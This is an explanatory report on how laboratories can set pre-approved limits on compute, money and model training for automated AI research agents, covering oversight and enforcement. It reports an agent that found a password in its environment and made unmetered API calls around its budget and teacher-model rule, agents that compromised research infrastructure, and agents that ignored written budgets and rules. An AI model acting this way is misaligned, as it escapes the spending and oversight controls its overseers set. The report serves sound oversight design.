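# Setting the limits of pre-approved experiment classes for automated AI research agents

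## What is a pre-approved experiment class, and why would a laboratory want one?

A pre-approved experiment class is a written set of limits within which an AI agent may start machine-learning experiments without asking a person first. It is a way to manage AI research at companies that build large models, which improve those models largely by trial. For example, a researcher trains a small model on a changed mix of data, or rewards correct answers in a new way, and compares the outcome with earlier ones. People used to do nearly all of this work, but they now hand much of it to automated research agents, which are AI systems that plan, code, launch and interpret experiments with little human help.

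A run is one execution of an experiment, from launch to stop, with its own identity and log. The simplest control over an agent is per-run sign-off, in which a person approves every run before it starts. Under a pre-approved class (or envelope), people approve the limits once, and the agent can then start any number of runs within them. A hypothetical class might allow any run that trains a model of under one billion parameters, uses at most 200 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one graphics processor working for one hour), reads only three named datasets and has no internet connection. The quantities and properties limited in this way are called limit variables. People still check the work through asynchronous review, which happens after a run has started or finished, so it does not delay the start. Escalation means sending a person any proposal that falls outside the class or that nobody can classify.

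### One experiment, from idea to result

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into four activities: choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. Epoch AI, a research organisation, uses six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. A person could step in at any of these phases.

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, an agent reads the logs of earlier runs and suspects that small models learn arithmetic better when the worked examples come late in training. Someone could ask at this point whether the question deserves any computing time. The agent then writes a plan that specifies the model size, the dataset, the two orderings and the measure of success, and a reviewer could check it. Next, the agent prepares the code and data files, which a colleague could review. Then it submits the job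 to the scheduler, the software that assigns processors to jobs.

Per-run sign-off happens at this launch. Until then the agent has produced mostly text and some cheap tests, but the launch occupies processors, spends money and starts creating a new set of model weights. More decisions follow the launch. Suppose training becomes unstable at three in the morning and the agent proposes restarting with a smaller learning rate. A restart is a new run, so under strict sign-off the agent waits until somebody wakes up. When the run ends, the agent reports that the late ordering performed better, and a person can accept this or ask for a repeat. Finally, somebody decides whether to use the late ordering in a large model.

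A pre-approved class lets an agent launch and restart experiments without a person's approval. People can still make the other decisions, and at present they seem to control the start and end of the research process. OpenAI wrote in *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) that its people still choose what to study and which findings to follow up, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what its coding agents wrote between January and August. Still, the launch is the last point at which a person can refuse an experiment with almost nothing lost, so a laboratory that gives up this check needs limits good enough to replace it.

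### How much of the work agents already do

In the same September report, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Before June 2026, agents in its research organisation ran for less total time than people worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Experiments per active experimenter were also at their highest since the company began counting in January 2025, although its computing power had grown considerably over the same period.

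A second report under the same title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026), has newer figures on how often agents finish a task on their own. The estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The rate depends heavily on the kind of work. It was 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them, and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. The figure for launching matters most here, because that is the step a class hands over to the agent. A failed launch may be no worse than a crashed job, but a laboratory that writes a class today should expect many of the runs inside it to fail in mundane ways, and should set its limits so that a failed run wastes little compute.

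Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports the company's warning that part of the improvement in these numbers may come from changes in which tasks researchers choose to delegate. The successes also include tasks in which a human intervened at least once, which made up over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the September data. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct.

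Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a different kind of measure in September 2026. It rated its research and development work on a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (fully autonomous). According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "leads" 26% of the work (AL4), meaning that it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. That share was less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 ("collaborates") or above, and none was at AL5.

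Anthropic's figures on supervision are more directly relevant to approval. In August, about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on its most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked every action before execution, usually within seconds, and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A separate system reviewed transcripts afterwards and flagged roughly 100,000 a week for further automated review, of which about 50 reached a human. At this scale, nobody is approving individual actions by hand, though people may still approve whole runs.

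Both companies measured themselves. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledged that no standard method exists and that using AI systems to rate AI-generated work carries its own risk. OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether its agents had succeeded. Outsiders have little to check these figures against, because evidence on the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases from companies, according to *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. The direction of change is probably right, since two companies with different methods both found steep growth within a year, but the exact percentages are less trustworthy.

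### What sign-off costs

Human attention has not grown at the same pace. By June 2026, human review of code had become the bottleneck inside Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The company called this a case of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering: when one part of a process speeds up, the slowest remaining part sets the pace. Sign-off on experiments can limit research in the same way, and a small calculation with invented numbers illustrates how large the problem can be.

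Suppose the agents in one research group propose 40 runs a day and a careful reviewer needs 30 minutes for each. Sign-off then takes 20 reviewer-hours a day, or two and a half people doing nothing else. If 90% of the proposals fall inside a pre-approved class, 36 runs start at once and four go to a reviewer, who needs two hours. In general:

reviewer-hours per day = proposals per day × hours per proposal × (1 − share inside the class)

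The two hours are a best case. They exclude any time people spend reviewing runs afterwards, and the four proposals outside the class will tend to be unusual. If each of those takes an hour to review, the daily total doubles to four hours.

By the same formula, if the agents become ten times as productive and make 400 proposals a day, a class that covers 90% of them leaves 20 hours of review, as much as the group had at the start. The class must cover 99% to bring review back to two hours. A laboratory whose agents keep getting faster will therefore face steady pressure to widen its classes, whether or not the extra runs are safe.

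If a group keeps per-run sign-off and has one reviewer with an eight-hour day, each of the 40 proposals gets 12 minutes instead of 30, and the reviewer will learn to approve by habit. A pre-approved class lets the reviewer spend the full half hour on the four proposals that need it. Classes also have drawbacks. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers who do less hands-on work could lose the detailed understanding they need to spot errors. Reading 40 proposals a day is tedious, but it is one way to keep that understanding. A careless limit can also do more damage than a careless approval of a single run, because it lets through every bad run of that kind until somebody notices.

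### Does approving a class count as approval?

In 2024, scientists from several countries, including Turing Award winners, proposed a red line for AI development at the International Dialogues on AI Safety. As Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) summarise it in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, no AI system should be able to improve itself or any other AI system without "explicit human approval and assistance". A research agent that trains models all night under a standing permission comes close to what the scientists had in mind, so it is fair to ask whether it crosses that line.

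Much depends on how broadly we read "improve". Almost every machine-learning experiment tries to make some model better at something, so a broad reading includes nearly all of them. A narrower reading covers only changes that end up in the agent itself or in a system that people go on to use. On that reading, the arithmetic experiment above improves nothing until somebody adopts the late ordering for a large model, and a person can still make that decision.

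A pre-approved class can most plausibly meet the "explicit human approval" part of the requirement. The approver has written down what the agent may do and signed it, which is more explicit than a hurried click on a proposal. The objection is that the approver has seen only a description, never the run itself. If the description omits something important, such as which model the agent starts from, nobody has meaningfully approved that feature. The class therefore counts as approval only to the extent that its limits cover the features a careful reviewer would have asked about.

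"Assistance" is harder to establish, because approving a class three months ago does not help with an experiment run today. If an agent has the idea, writes the code, starts the run and interprets the outcome, no person has assisted with that experiment. A laboratory could answer that people chose the research question and will decide what to do with the result. That answer holds only while people do both, and OpenAI's claim that they do is about September 2026. A class that lets agents feed results straight into the next generation of models, with no human decision in between, would break the red line on either reading.

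The statement does not settle these points. Clymer and colleagues write that the criteria for meaningful human approval "remain unclear", and their paper, which grew out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants, proposes practical safeguards instead. For example, they say developers should be able to detect agents that misuse computing power, such as by starting unauthorised training runs, and the tools they suggest include compute limits on experiments. A developer can detect an unauthorised run only if it has specified which runs are authorised, and it can do this in advance by defining a pre-approved class.

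They want this safeguard in place by the time agents "automate most internal research and engineering", which they define as the point where losing the agents would hurt a laboratory's productivity more than laying off half its engineers and researchers. That point may be close. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months, the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. That is not much below half, though a stated preference in a company survey is weak evidence about productivity.

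### The nearest published document

None of these sources gives a laboratory's full class of permitted experiments. The closest thing is a proposal by Chan and colleagues for "AI permission lists", one of 14 metrics they suggest for tracking how far AI research has become automated. A permission list records which actions AI systems may take and what level of human review, if any, each one needs. Their examples include changing code already in production, starting a training run, deploying a model and accessing sensitive data or systems. A company would report the default permission level for each action and any notable departures from it.

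They rate the idea as fairly feasible, because a company that uses research agents has already had to decide what the agents may do. It still has to write this down, define which actions are worth listing, collect the permissions from different teams and keep the list up to date. They also see weaknesses. Practice may differ from the document if exceptions are easy to get or people approve requests with little scrutiny. The actions must be specific enough to be meaningful but general enough to compare across companies. Publishing a detailed list could also reveal security practices to an attacker.

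For approving experiments, the larger gap is that Chan and colleagues designed the list as a measurement, to show outsiders and managers how much freedom agents have. An entry reading "initiate training runs: no review required" would serve that purpose well but would be useless as a limit, because it covers both a ten-minute test and a three-month training run. To turn the entry into a class, somebody has to specify how large the run may be, which weights it may start from, what data it may read and what it may connect to, and then enforce those limits.

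### Three tests for a limit

Whether a proposed limit is worth having comes down to three questions.

A limit should cap a variable that tracks the risk. An experiment's lines of code are easy to count and cap, but a short program can do as much damage as a long one. A limit can also track one risk and miss a related one. In August 2026, after early evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, OpenAI confined work on that model to more secure environments. Over the following week, the processors allotted to Astra-class training and experiments fell by 59.2%, but the allotment to other models rose enough to offset about 85% of the drop. The restriction did what the company wanted for Astra, but it would have failed almost completely as a limit on total training.

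The limits of a pre-approved class need to use variables that people can observe before a run starts. A limit that people can check only afterward is a rule for reviewing results and cannot stop a launch. For example, a reviewer would like to know whether a training run will produce a model with dangerous abilities, but nobody can measure that before the model exists.

A limit should be enforceable by something outside the agent, because an instruction in the agent's prompt works only if the agent cooperates. A job scheduler or network gateway can refuse an action whether or not the agent cooperates. OpenAI used this kind of external control on 20 July 2026. After discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it shut down the container service on which training ran, and later restored it with tighter restrictions. Clymer and colleagues set a stricter standard, arguing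 that unless a developer has strong evidence that its agents are trustworthy, its controls must withstand the agents' deliberate attempts to subvert them, including attempts on the scheduler itself.

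## How can compute, time and money be capped during a run?

The hypothetical class in the previous section limited each run to 200 GPU-hours. The choice of unit matters because a scheduler can count some units directly but only estimate others.

The most basic unit of compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as a multiplication. Training compute is the total number of FLOPs used in training. A GPU-hour is one GPU assigned to a job for one hour, whether it is busy or idle. Wall-clock time is the time from launch to stop, so a job that runs on eight GPUs for ten hours of wall-clock time uses 80 GPU-hours. Companies that sell access to language models through an API (an interface that other programs can call) charge by the token, a word or piece of a word that the model reads or writes. A single dollar figure can cover both processors and API calls.

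### From operations to dollars

For a standard language model, researchers estimate training compute with a short formula that Kaplan and colleagues (2020) popularised in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*:

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is the number of FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of training tokens. Processing a token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or two FLOP. Calculating how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many, or four more FLOP per parameter.

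Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens therefore takes 6 × 10^9 × 2 × 10^10 = 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP. If a GPU sustains 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, the job takes 300,000 seconds, or about 83 GPU-hours. At an assumed rental price of $3 per GPU-hour, it costs about $250. Eight GPUs would finish it in a little over ten hours at the same cost if the work divides evenly. The 200 GPU-hours of the hypothetical class provide 2.9 × 10^20 FLOP at this speed, enough to train the same model on 48 billion tokens.

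The formula omits part of the arithmetic for very long texts. It also omits the compute used to generate text during reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is trained on its scores. Generating a token takes about 2N FLOP, and a run may generate far more text than the model is trained on. For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, N must be the number in use.

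Testing a model can take more compute than training one. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* cites IBM Research's estimate that HELM, a broad set of language-model tests, can take up to 1,000 GPU-hours for one 13-billion-parameter model. That is 12 times as many GPU-hours as the training run above used, although the model is 13 times larger. A limit on "training compute" would exclude those hours, so a limit on a whole run should cover every job the agent starts.

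### Why a scheduler can only bound FLOP from above

A job scheduler records how many GPUs a job holds and for how long, so it can multiply the two and end the job when the product reaches the cap. When a job runs out of time, Slurm, a widely used scheduler, signals it to finish, then kills it after a short wait. If the code saves its progress regularly, the laboratory loses only the work since the last save.

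Schedulers have no comparable count of FLOP. A training program can report one, but the agent may have written that program. What the scheduler can calculate is a ceiling:

most FLOP possible = number of GPUs × seconds × peak FLOP per second

Nvidia's published peak for its H100 chip is about 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers. In 83 GPU-hours, one H100 could perform at most 3.0 × 10^20 FLOP, which is 2.5 times what the example run needed. The run used 40% of the chip's peak, a share that engineers call utilisation. Inefficient code might reach only 10%, in which case this maximum would be ten times the compute actually used.

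This error is on the safe side, because a run that stays under the ceiling cannot have exceeded the permitted FLOP. However, it can also stop legitimate runs before they finish. If a class permits 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP and the scheduler assumes peak speed, it must stop the example run after 34 GPU-hours, when training is only 40% complete. A laboratory could tighten the estimate by using the chips' counters, which record how busy their arithmetic units are.

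The ceiling also depends on the chip and on number precision, which is how many bits the chip uses to store each number. Fewer bits make the arithmetic faster but less exact. The table applies the 200 GPU-hour limit to three generations of Nvidia chips, using Nvidia's published peak speeds without the speedup it advertises for skipping zeros.

| Chip and number format | Peak FLOP per second | Most FLOP in 200 GPU-hours | Most training tokens for a 1-billion-parameter model |
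|---|---|---|---|
| A100, 16-bit | 3.1 × 10^14 | 2.2 × 10^20 | 37 billion |
| H100, 16-bit | 9.9 × 10^14 | 7.1 × 10^20 | 119 billion |
| H100, 8-bit | 2.0 × 10^15 | 1.4 × 10^21 | 237 billion |
| B200, 8-bit | 4.5 × 10^15 | 3.2 × 10^21 | 540 billion |
| B200, 4-bit | 9.0 × 10^15 | 6.5 × 10^21 | 1,080 billion |

The same written limit permits 29 times as much arithmetic in the last row as in the first. A laboratory that replaces its chips without changing its classes therefore loosens the limit on every class, even though real runs fall well short of these peaks and training with 4-bit numbers is harder to get right. It can avoid this by naming the chip in the limit or by setting a conversion rate between chips. One B200 hour would count as about 2.3 H100 hours, based on peak speed at equal precision.

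A limit in FLOP avoids the problem of faster chips, but strictly it covers only floating-point operations. A run could get around it by using integer arithmetic, so the limit should explicitly include integer operations.

Regulators who set legal thresholds in FLOP face the same measurement problem. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, the European Commission lets companies estimate training compute from their GPU use or from the model's architecture. *Training compute thresholds*, a collection of studies on the EU's AI Act, discusses how hard it is to estimate compute for complex architectures and calls for standard methods.

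A laboratory can use both methods on the same run. The agent declares N and D before launch, and the scheduler records the GPU-hours used. If the formula predicts 83 GPU-hours and the job used 200, either the code was slow or the job did something the agent had not declared. A reviewer should look at the run either way.

### Telling an agent its budget

An enforced cap doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation, though it is simpler to write the budget into the agent's instructions and let the agent manage it. One set of experiments used both methods.

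In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran what they call shadow evaluations. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. An agent worked on each question without seeing the original paper, and the paper's authors then graded the result as if reviewing it for a conference. One question was whether personality traits of language models can be measured and controlled through changes to their weights. The other was how to build a detector that raises an alarm when a model for tabular data becomes less accurate on new data.

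The main runs used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and keeps it working). Each agent had $3,000 for API calls, separate GPU credit and six days to work (a 120-hour deadline plus a 24-hour extension). It could check its spending and remaining time at any moment.

The agents handled the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Both agents left most of their money unspent, although the researchers had encouraged them to use it. R&D World reports that they spent $1,130 on API use for the personality question and $1,235 for the detector. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own AI reviewer had rejected the paper again.

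Kirgis and colleagues then repeated the detector experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the company's own scaffold. This agent spent the full $3,000 in just over two days and left nearly 100 hours unused. It spent most of the money trying out hypotheses before it began to scale up a solution, and had only a few hundred dollars left for writing the paper.

The agents did not reliably follow the written rules. Both main papers ran onto a tenth page despite a nine-page limit, and both abstracts were too long. One agent never used its paid credit for an outside AI review. The agents acknowledged the rules on exploration time early in the run but later ignored them. Kirgis and colleagues attribute this drift partly to how the scaffold handles memory in long runs. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so the scaffold replaces older text with summaries, which can weaken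 the instructions. A counter in the scheduler avoids this problem because it does not depend on the model's memory.

The exploration rule included a partial barrier that stopped an agent from starting to write its paper in the first 48 hours, unless a subagent (a second AI worker that the agent can call) judged the exploration sufficient. A barrier that another AI system can lift is much closer to an instruction than it looks. The agent on the personality question had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

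By contrast, the spending cap held. In the GPT-5.6 Sol run, a loop outside the agent checked whether any budget had run out, and the agent did not receive another $3,000 to make up for its poor planning. The deadline was less strict, because the researchers extended it by a day to see how well the agents could do.

This evidence comes from five runs, including two pilots, on two papers. Some members of the core team disclose that they are publicly known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. That could bias their judgement of the agents' creativity, but it can hardly affect a page count or a bill. The team also spent over a hundred hours on the logs, according to its own summary, AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. The runs cannot show whether an agent with a purely written budget would have overspent, since two of the three stopped far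 below the limit.

Ramp Labs' *Coding agents ignore their own budgets* tests the written budget more directly. Ramp sells software for controlling company spending, so it has a commercial interest in the answer. Its researcher gave GPT-5.4 real programming problems with a budget of 50,000 tokens and put a live count of the remaining tokens in the prompt. In more than 14,000 agent messages across several model families, no agent mentioned the budget, and neither spending nor success rates changed noticeably. Agents had a tool for requesting more tokens but did not use it in over 5,000 turns.

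When the researcher forced the agent to choose between stopping and continuing at the limit, it continued 79% of the time under neutral wording and 97% of the time when continuing was the default. He then gave the decision to a separate model that saw only the task and the state of the work. On 100 cases, half of which called for continuing, six models chose correctly between 49% and 67% of the time. Their accuracy fell to between 6% and 52% after they received wrong advice from a supposed colleague.

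These results concern short coding tasks and somewhat older models, but they are relevant to whether a laboratory should let an AI system grant small extensions. Extensions may keep a good run from being stopped overnight, but they also become the weakest part of the cap. If a class permits them at all, it should fix their size and number in advance and require a person to decide on anything further.

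### A metered budget, step by step

A scheduler can cap GPU-hours inside one cluster, but a research agent also uses other resources, such as test runs and answers from other models. *RSIGym* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that counts several kinds of work against one budget. In its experiments, an agent tries to raise a smaller model's test scores by changing that model's training data, training settings or harness (the code through which the model uses tools).

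The agent works in a container with no GPU and must call one of five services for everything expensive. These services train models, run them, query frontier models, score candidates and provide isolated computers for other tasks. The platform keeps the passwords for the companies behind these services. The agent gets a single key for its run, and a central authorisation service stores the key's budget and permissions.

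Suppose an agent has $40 left and submits a training job. The training service first checks with the authorisation service that the key permits this job and that money remains. If so, the job starts in the background, and the agent can do other things while it runs. The job reports its accumulated cost as it proceeds. If it finishes at $25, the service records the charge and the agent has $15 left. If the money runs out first, the platform stops the job partway through, and the agent can't make any more calls that cost money.

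The authorisation service keeps an itemised ledger of these costs, so a reviewer does not depend on the agent's own account. Meng and colleagues describe the budget control as "fail-closed", meaning that it refuses a request when it cannot complete its check. If it instead let calls through when the meter broke, an agent could spend without limit.

An agent can still overspend when the service checks its balance before each call and charges it afterward. Suppose an agent has $10 left and submits 20 scoring jobs at once, each of which will cost $5. Each job passes its check because the account still holds $10, so all 20 start and the bill comes to $100. The usual remedy is for the service to reserve each job's maximum cost at submission and return the unused part at the end. A training job needs this less, because its cost is visible while it runs.

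The main experiments gave each run a budget of $500. Six research agents did five runs each, and each agent's total spending ranged from $161.73 for GPT-6 Sol to $2,083.50 for Claude Opus 5.5, which averaged $417 a run. None of four further runs with $1,000 budgets spent the full amount. The published runs may therefore have triggered the stop rarely or never, so they are better evidence that a shared meter is practical than that it would stop an agent that tries to keep spending.

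### Why API calls belong on the same meter

The $500 did not cover the cost of running the research agent's own model. Meng and colleagues paid for that through a separate account, and the password was available inside the agent's container. In one run, Claude Opus 5 listed its environment variables (settings that programs can read) shortly after starting and found the password. It wrote scripts that sent requests to about 14 models and checked its remaining budget before and after each request. The balance did not change, which confirmed that these calls were not charged to the agent's budget.

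A separate monitoring agent reported the activity, and the researchers stopped the run. By then 15 requests had succeeded, at a cost of about six cents. The amount was trivial, but the budget could not limit spending through this route, which also bypassed a rule about which models the agent could use as teachers. Ramp's agents had shown no interest in their meter, but a laboratory cannot rely on other agents being as indifferent to a budget.

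The agent's own inference (running a model rather than training it) can also account for most of the cost. In the shadow evaluation on personality traits, the agent spent $392 on GPUs and $1,130 on API calls. In the detector experiment, it spent $69 and $1,235. A cap on GPU-hours alone would have covered 26% of the spending in the first and 5% in the second.

API calls can also replace training compute. An agent can use paid API calls to have a strong model generate thousands of worked examples, then train a small model on them, a technique called distillation. The small model gains ability from computation on someone else's processors, while the scheduler records only a short job that uses little compute. PPC Land reports that the European Commission counts synthetic data generation towards training compute. A laboratory should do the same when it defines a run's budget.

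The benchmark in *Agent in a Bottle* (Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues, 2026) shows one way to count inference toward a run's limits. The agent must label millions of similar items, far too many to send to a large model one by one, so it has to build something that uses less compute, such as a small trained model or a program. It gets one A100 GPU, ten hours and 5 million tokens, and its calls to its own model's API count toward the same token budget. The harness ends the run when either the time or the tokens run out.

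The tokens carry different weights, because they cost different amounts to process:

weighted tokens = new input + 0.1 × cached input + 2 × output

Cached input is text that the model has recently processed, so the provider can reuse the earlier work. It makes up much of an agent's traffic because the agent resends its growing history to the model at each step. A raw token count would therefore mostly penalize long histories. Suppose a step uses 55,000 cached tokens, 5,000 new ones and 1,000 tokens of output. The raw total is 61,000, but with weights of 0.1, 1 and 2 the total is 5,500 + 5,000 + 2,000 = 12,500. The budget of 5 million lasts for 400 such steps with weights and only 81 without them.

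Weighted tokens are still a poor substitute for dollars when a class allows several models. Sonthalia and colleagues report that, with the same token budget, Claude Opus 5 cost an average of $29.02 per run and GLM 5.3 Flash cost $0.81. The agents did not all use the same share of their tokens, but price differences this large would outweigh most other errors in a budget. A laboratory can set the budget in weighted tokens when a class allows one model, and in dollars at list prices when it allows several. List prices also work inside AI companies, where a team may pay nothing for its own company's models and a budget based on actual payments would count that use as zero.

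The ten-hour limit also caps training compute indirectly. One A100 running at its 16-bit peak for ten hours performs about 1.1 × 10^19 FLOP, less than a tenth of what the 1-billion-parameter example requires. If the agent is confined to a fixed machine and cannot rent another, a time limit is enough to rule out large training runs.

### What a unit of compute achieves

Caps on GPU-hours, tokens and dollars limit what a run consumes, but not what it produces. As training methods and model designs improve, a later experiment can reach the same result with fewer FLOP, which researchers call algorithmic progress.

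In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho and colleagues (2024) fitted a statistical model to the results of language models published between 2012 and 2023. Their widely used estimate is that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of five to 14 months. At that rate, a limit of 200 GPU-hours left unchanged for a year would end up permitting work that would have taken about 570 GPU-hours at the start, with a range of about 360 to 1,060 across the confidence interval.

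Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, dispute how far this average applies to small models. The earlier estimate implies a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, or roughly 2.5 times a year. When they tested individual innovations in small experiments and added estimates from other studies, they could account for less than a 100-fold gain, or at most about 1.5 times a year. Most of the remaining gain came from changes that help more as compute grows, above all the switch to the transformer, the design behind current language models.

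Pre-approved classes consist mostly of small runs, so the slower rate may be the more relevant one. This is mildly reassuring, but a discovery from a small permitted run may bring much larger gains at large scale, where the small run's limit does not apply. Both estimates also end in 2023, before agents took over much of the work of improving training. Kirgis and colleagues list a 2026 experiment by the company Prime Intellect in which agents beat the human baseline on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a set quality as quickly as possible. An agent that does this kind of research inside a class increases how much it can do within its own limit.

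Results also vary a great deal at a fixed point in time. In RSIGym, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash spent $1,095.60 over its five runs and closed an average of 43% of the gap to a perfect score. Claude Opus 5.5 spent nearly twice as much and closed 45%. In a separate run, Claude Opus 5 rewrote the harness around a model without changing the model's weights, and its score on a test of command-line tasks rose from 30% to 41%. A limit on training compute would not have restricted that improvement. These are single runs, and the agents had seen the test tasks during development, so the exact gains are uncertain. Still, the results make it hard to argue that capping spending also caps capability.

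A fixed compute limit allows more research as methods become more efficient. A laboratory can measure this change by repeating a reference task, such as training a small model to a fixed score, every few months with the best methods its agents have found. If the task took 80 GPU-hours when the class was approved and now takes 40, a limit of 200 GPU-hours allows about twice as much research of that kind as it did then, and the limit needs to be approved again.

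## How can a ban on training successor-scale models be defined?

A laboratory can keep a compute limit up to date by reapproving it, but it may also want to prevent any pre-approved run from producing a model that could take the agent's place. A model is successor-scale if the resources or starting point used in its training could let it replace or surpass the agent's own model. A scheduler cannot check whether a model could do this, so a ban has to use some measurable property instead. The choice of property affects whether even quite ordinary experiments are banned.

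### Four experiments to sort

Suppose the agent's own model has 1 trillion parameters and its developer trained it on 50 trillion tokens. Its estimated training compute is 3 × 10^26 FLOP, using the 6ND formula. The agent proposes four experiments.

In one, it trains a small model with 1 billion parameters from scratch on 20 billion tokens of ordinary text. This is the 83 GPU-hour run from the previous section, which uses 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP.

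Another is a fine-tune, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. The agent trains a copy of its own weights on 10,000 worked examples of 2,000 tokens each. That takes 6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^7 = 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP, the same as training the small model.

The agent also plans to distil its own model into a much weaker one. Its model generates 2 billion tokens of solutions, and the agent trains an openly available 10-billion-parameter model on them. Training again takes 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP, and generating the solutions takes another 4 × 10^21 FLOP.

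In the remaining proposal, the agent rewrites its own scaffold, without any training, so that it keeps better notes and tries several solutions to each problem.

A careful reviewer would approve the small model quickly but would want to review the fine-tune, because the resulting model starts with all the agent's capabilities, and 10,000 examples may be enough to add a skill or remove a safeguard. The distilled model will probably be weaker than its teacher overall, but it could nearly match it on the tasks it was trained on, at about a hundredth of the running cost. The new scaffold matters if the agent goes on to use it. The table shows which of these experiments each version of the ban would stop.

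| What the ban forbids | Small model from scratch | Fine-tune of the agent's weights | Distillation | New scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A run of more than 10^24 FLOP | no | no | no | no |
| A run that uses over a third of the compute behind the agent's model | no | no | no | no |
| A model whose total compute, earlier training included, exceeds 10^24 FLOP | no | yes | only if the teacher's training counts | no |
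| Training the agent's weights or their descendants | no | yes | only if learning from outputs counts as descent | no |
| A model that matches the agent in tests | no | unknown before the run | unknown before the run | only if the test includes the scaffold |
| Training meant to produce a replacement | no | depends on the stated aim | depends on the stated aim | no |

### Absolute ceilings

A definition could borrow numbers from several existing texts. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, covers what it calls frontier models (full text in AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission applies the EU's AI Act. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues,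 2025) contains a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a halt to progress towards AI far beyond human ability. The paper, from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, acknowledges that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

| Text | Threshold | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | the developer must publish a transparency report by the time of release |
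| EU AI Act | more than 10^25 FLOP in total | the law presumes "high-impact capabilities", and the provider must notify the Commission |
| EU guidelines | more than 10^23 FLOP, for a model that generates language, or images or video from text | the Commission normally treats it as a general-purpose model |
| EU guidelines | a modification that uses more than a third of the original model's training compute | the company that made the change takes on a provider's duties |
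| Draft agreement | more than 10^24 FLOP | ban |
| Draft agreement | more than 10^23 FLOP of post-training | ban |
| Draft agreement | more than 10^22 FLOP | prior approval and monitoring |

Only the draft agreement contains a ban. The two laws set out who must report to whom, and a threshold chosen for that purpose is a poor guide to what an unsupervised agent should be allowed to train.

The draft agreement's lowest band works much like a pre-approved class, because anyone may train below 10^22 FLOP without asking. Above that level, the developer must hand over all its training code and data, along with an estimate of the compute. On-site inspectors from the United States and China must then approve the run in writing and check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list. The international body that oversees the agreement also approves in advance a set of small changes that the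 developer may make during training.

Scher and colleagues say that a run of 10^22 FLOP would take 16 H100 chips about a week, which assumes the chips run at peak speed. At the 40% utilisation of the earlier example, it would take 18 days. A typical pre-approved experiment needs far less compute than that. The hypothetical limit of 200 GPU-hours stays below 10^22 FLOP even on the fastest chip in the previous section's table. Adding "and no run above 10^24 FLOP" to a class that already has such a cap therefore changes nothing. The ceiling mainly guards against somebody later raising the cap without thinking about successors.

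Algorithmic progress also loosens absolute compute ceilings, by a factor of about three a year on the figure that Scher and colleagues use. They describe DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, as close to the state of the art in August 2025. After a year of progress at that rate, a permitted run of 10^24 FLOP could match it. Their draft responds by restricting research into better training methods, but that doesn't help a laboratory whose agents do that research. The draft also lets the head of the technical body change a threshold immediately if waiting would create a security risk, though the change lapses after 30 days unless the executive council approves it. A laboratory could more easily copy this provision, by giving one person the same power to tighten an experiment class.

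California has made its compute threshold harder to change. Late amendments to SB 53 excluded models below the threshold and removed a power of the Attorney General to adjust part of the law by regulation, according to a California Assembly analysis. According to the law's opening findings, however, models behind the frontier may one day pose a catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

### A share of the agent's own compute

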